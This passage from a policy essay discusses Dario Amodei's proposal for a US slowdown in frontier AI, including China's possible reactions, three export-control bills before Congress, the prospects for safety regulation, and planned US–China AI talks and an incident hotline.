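Bauschard's last objection is that a large American lead might make China think its time to respond is running out. He cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that if China's leaders thought American companies were close to AGI, they might act against Taiwan or disrupt the American projects while they still could. Slowing down should make this less likely. But Amodei would combine it with tighter controls on chips, and America can slow down for longer the more China is held back, so Chinese leaders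 might not see much restraint in the slowdown.

### China in Congress

To address the worry about China, Amodei proposed passing two kinds of law together. One would slow American companies, and the other would hold China back through tighter export controls, better security and a crackdown on distillation.

Several bills before Congress deal with the second part. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists three that Amodei supports. The MATCH Act would press allies that make chipmaking equipment to adopt America's limits on sales to China. The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress block exports of advanced chips, much as it can block arms sales. The Chip Security Act would make exporters check where their chips end up. In the arithmetic above, all three would lower the rival's speed or stop it from rising. None would slow an American company, so passing them without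 safety rules would increase the lead but wouldn't require companies to use any of it for safety.

Safety rules face more opposition. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's proposals met a "chilly reception outside Anthropic". Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority, but Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that the administration would veto anything they passed. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects the threat of a veto to favour lighter rules. But the administration has moved a little. Amodei noted that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, issued after his first essay, recommended steps similar to his proposal for embedded evaluators.

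### Talks with Beijing

At first, neither government took up the idea of slowing down. Parekh summarized the weekend after the September essay as "Washington and Beijing pass". Smith (2026) argued in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* that an American slowdown would need China's leaders to become properly scared of AI too.

The two governments were already planning a dialogue on AI for that September. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, urged both countries to share their concerns about loss of control and start discussing how to moderate the speed of development, though it didn't expect a treaty. Trump hosted Xi Jinping for a state visit the same month, and the White House announced steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

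A hotline could stop one country from mistaking the other's runaway AI for a deliberate attack. It doesn't limit how fast either country develops AI or let either check on the other, and by early December they had announced no agreement that would do either. Such an agreement could provide far more time than America's lead can. If both countries developed AI at half speed, a six-month lead would stay at six months, and the extra time would last as long as both kept to the deal.
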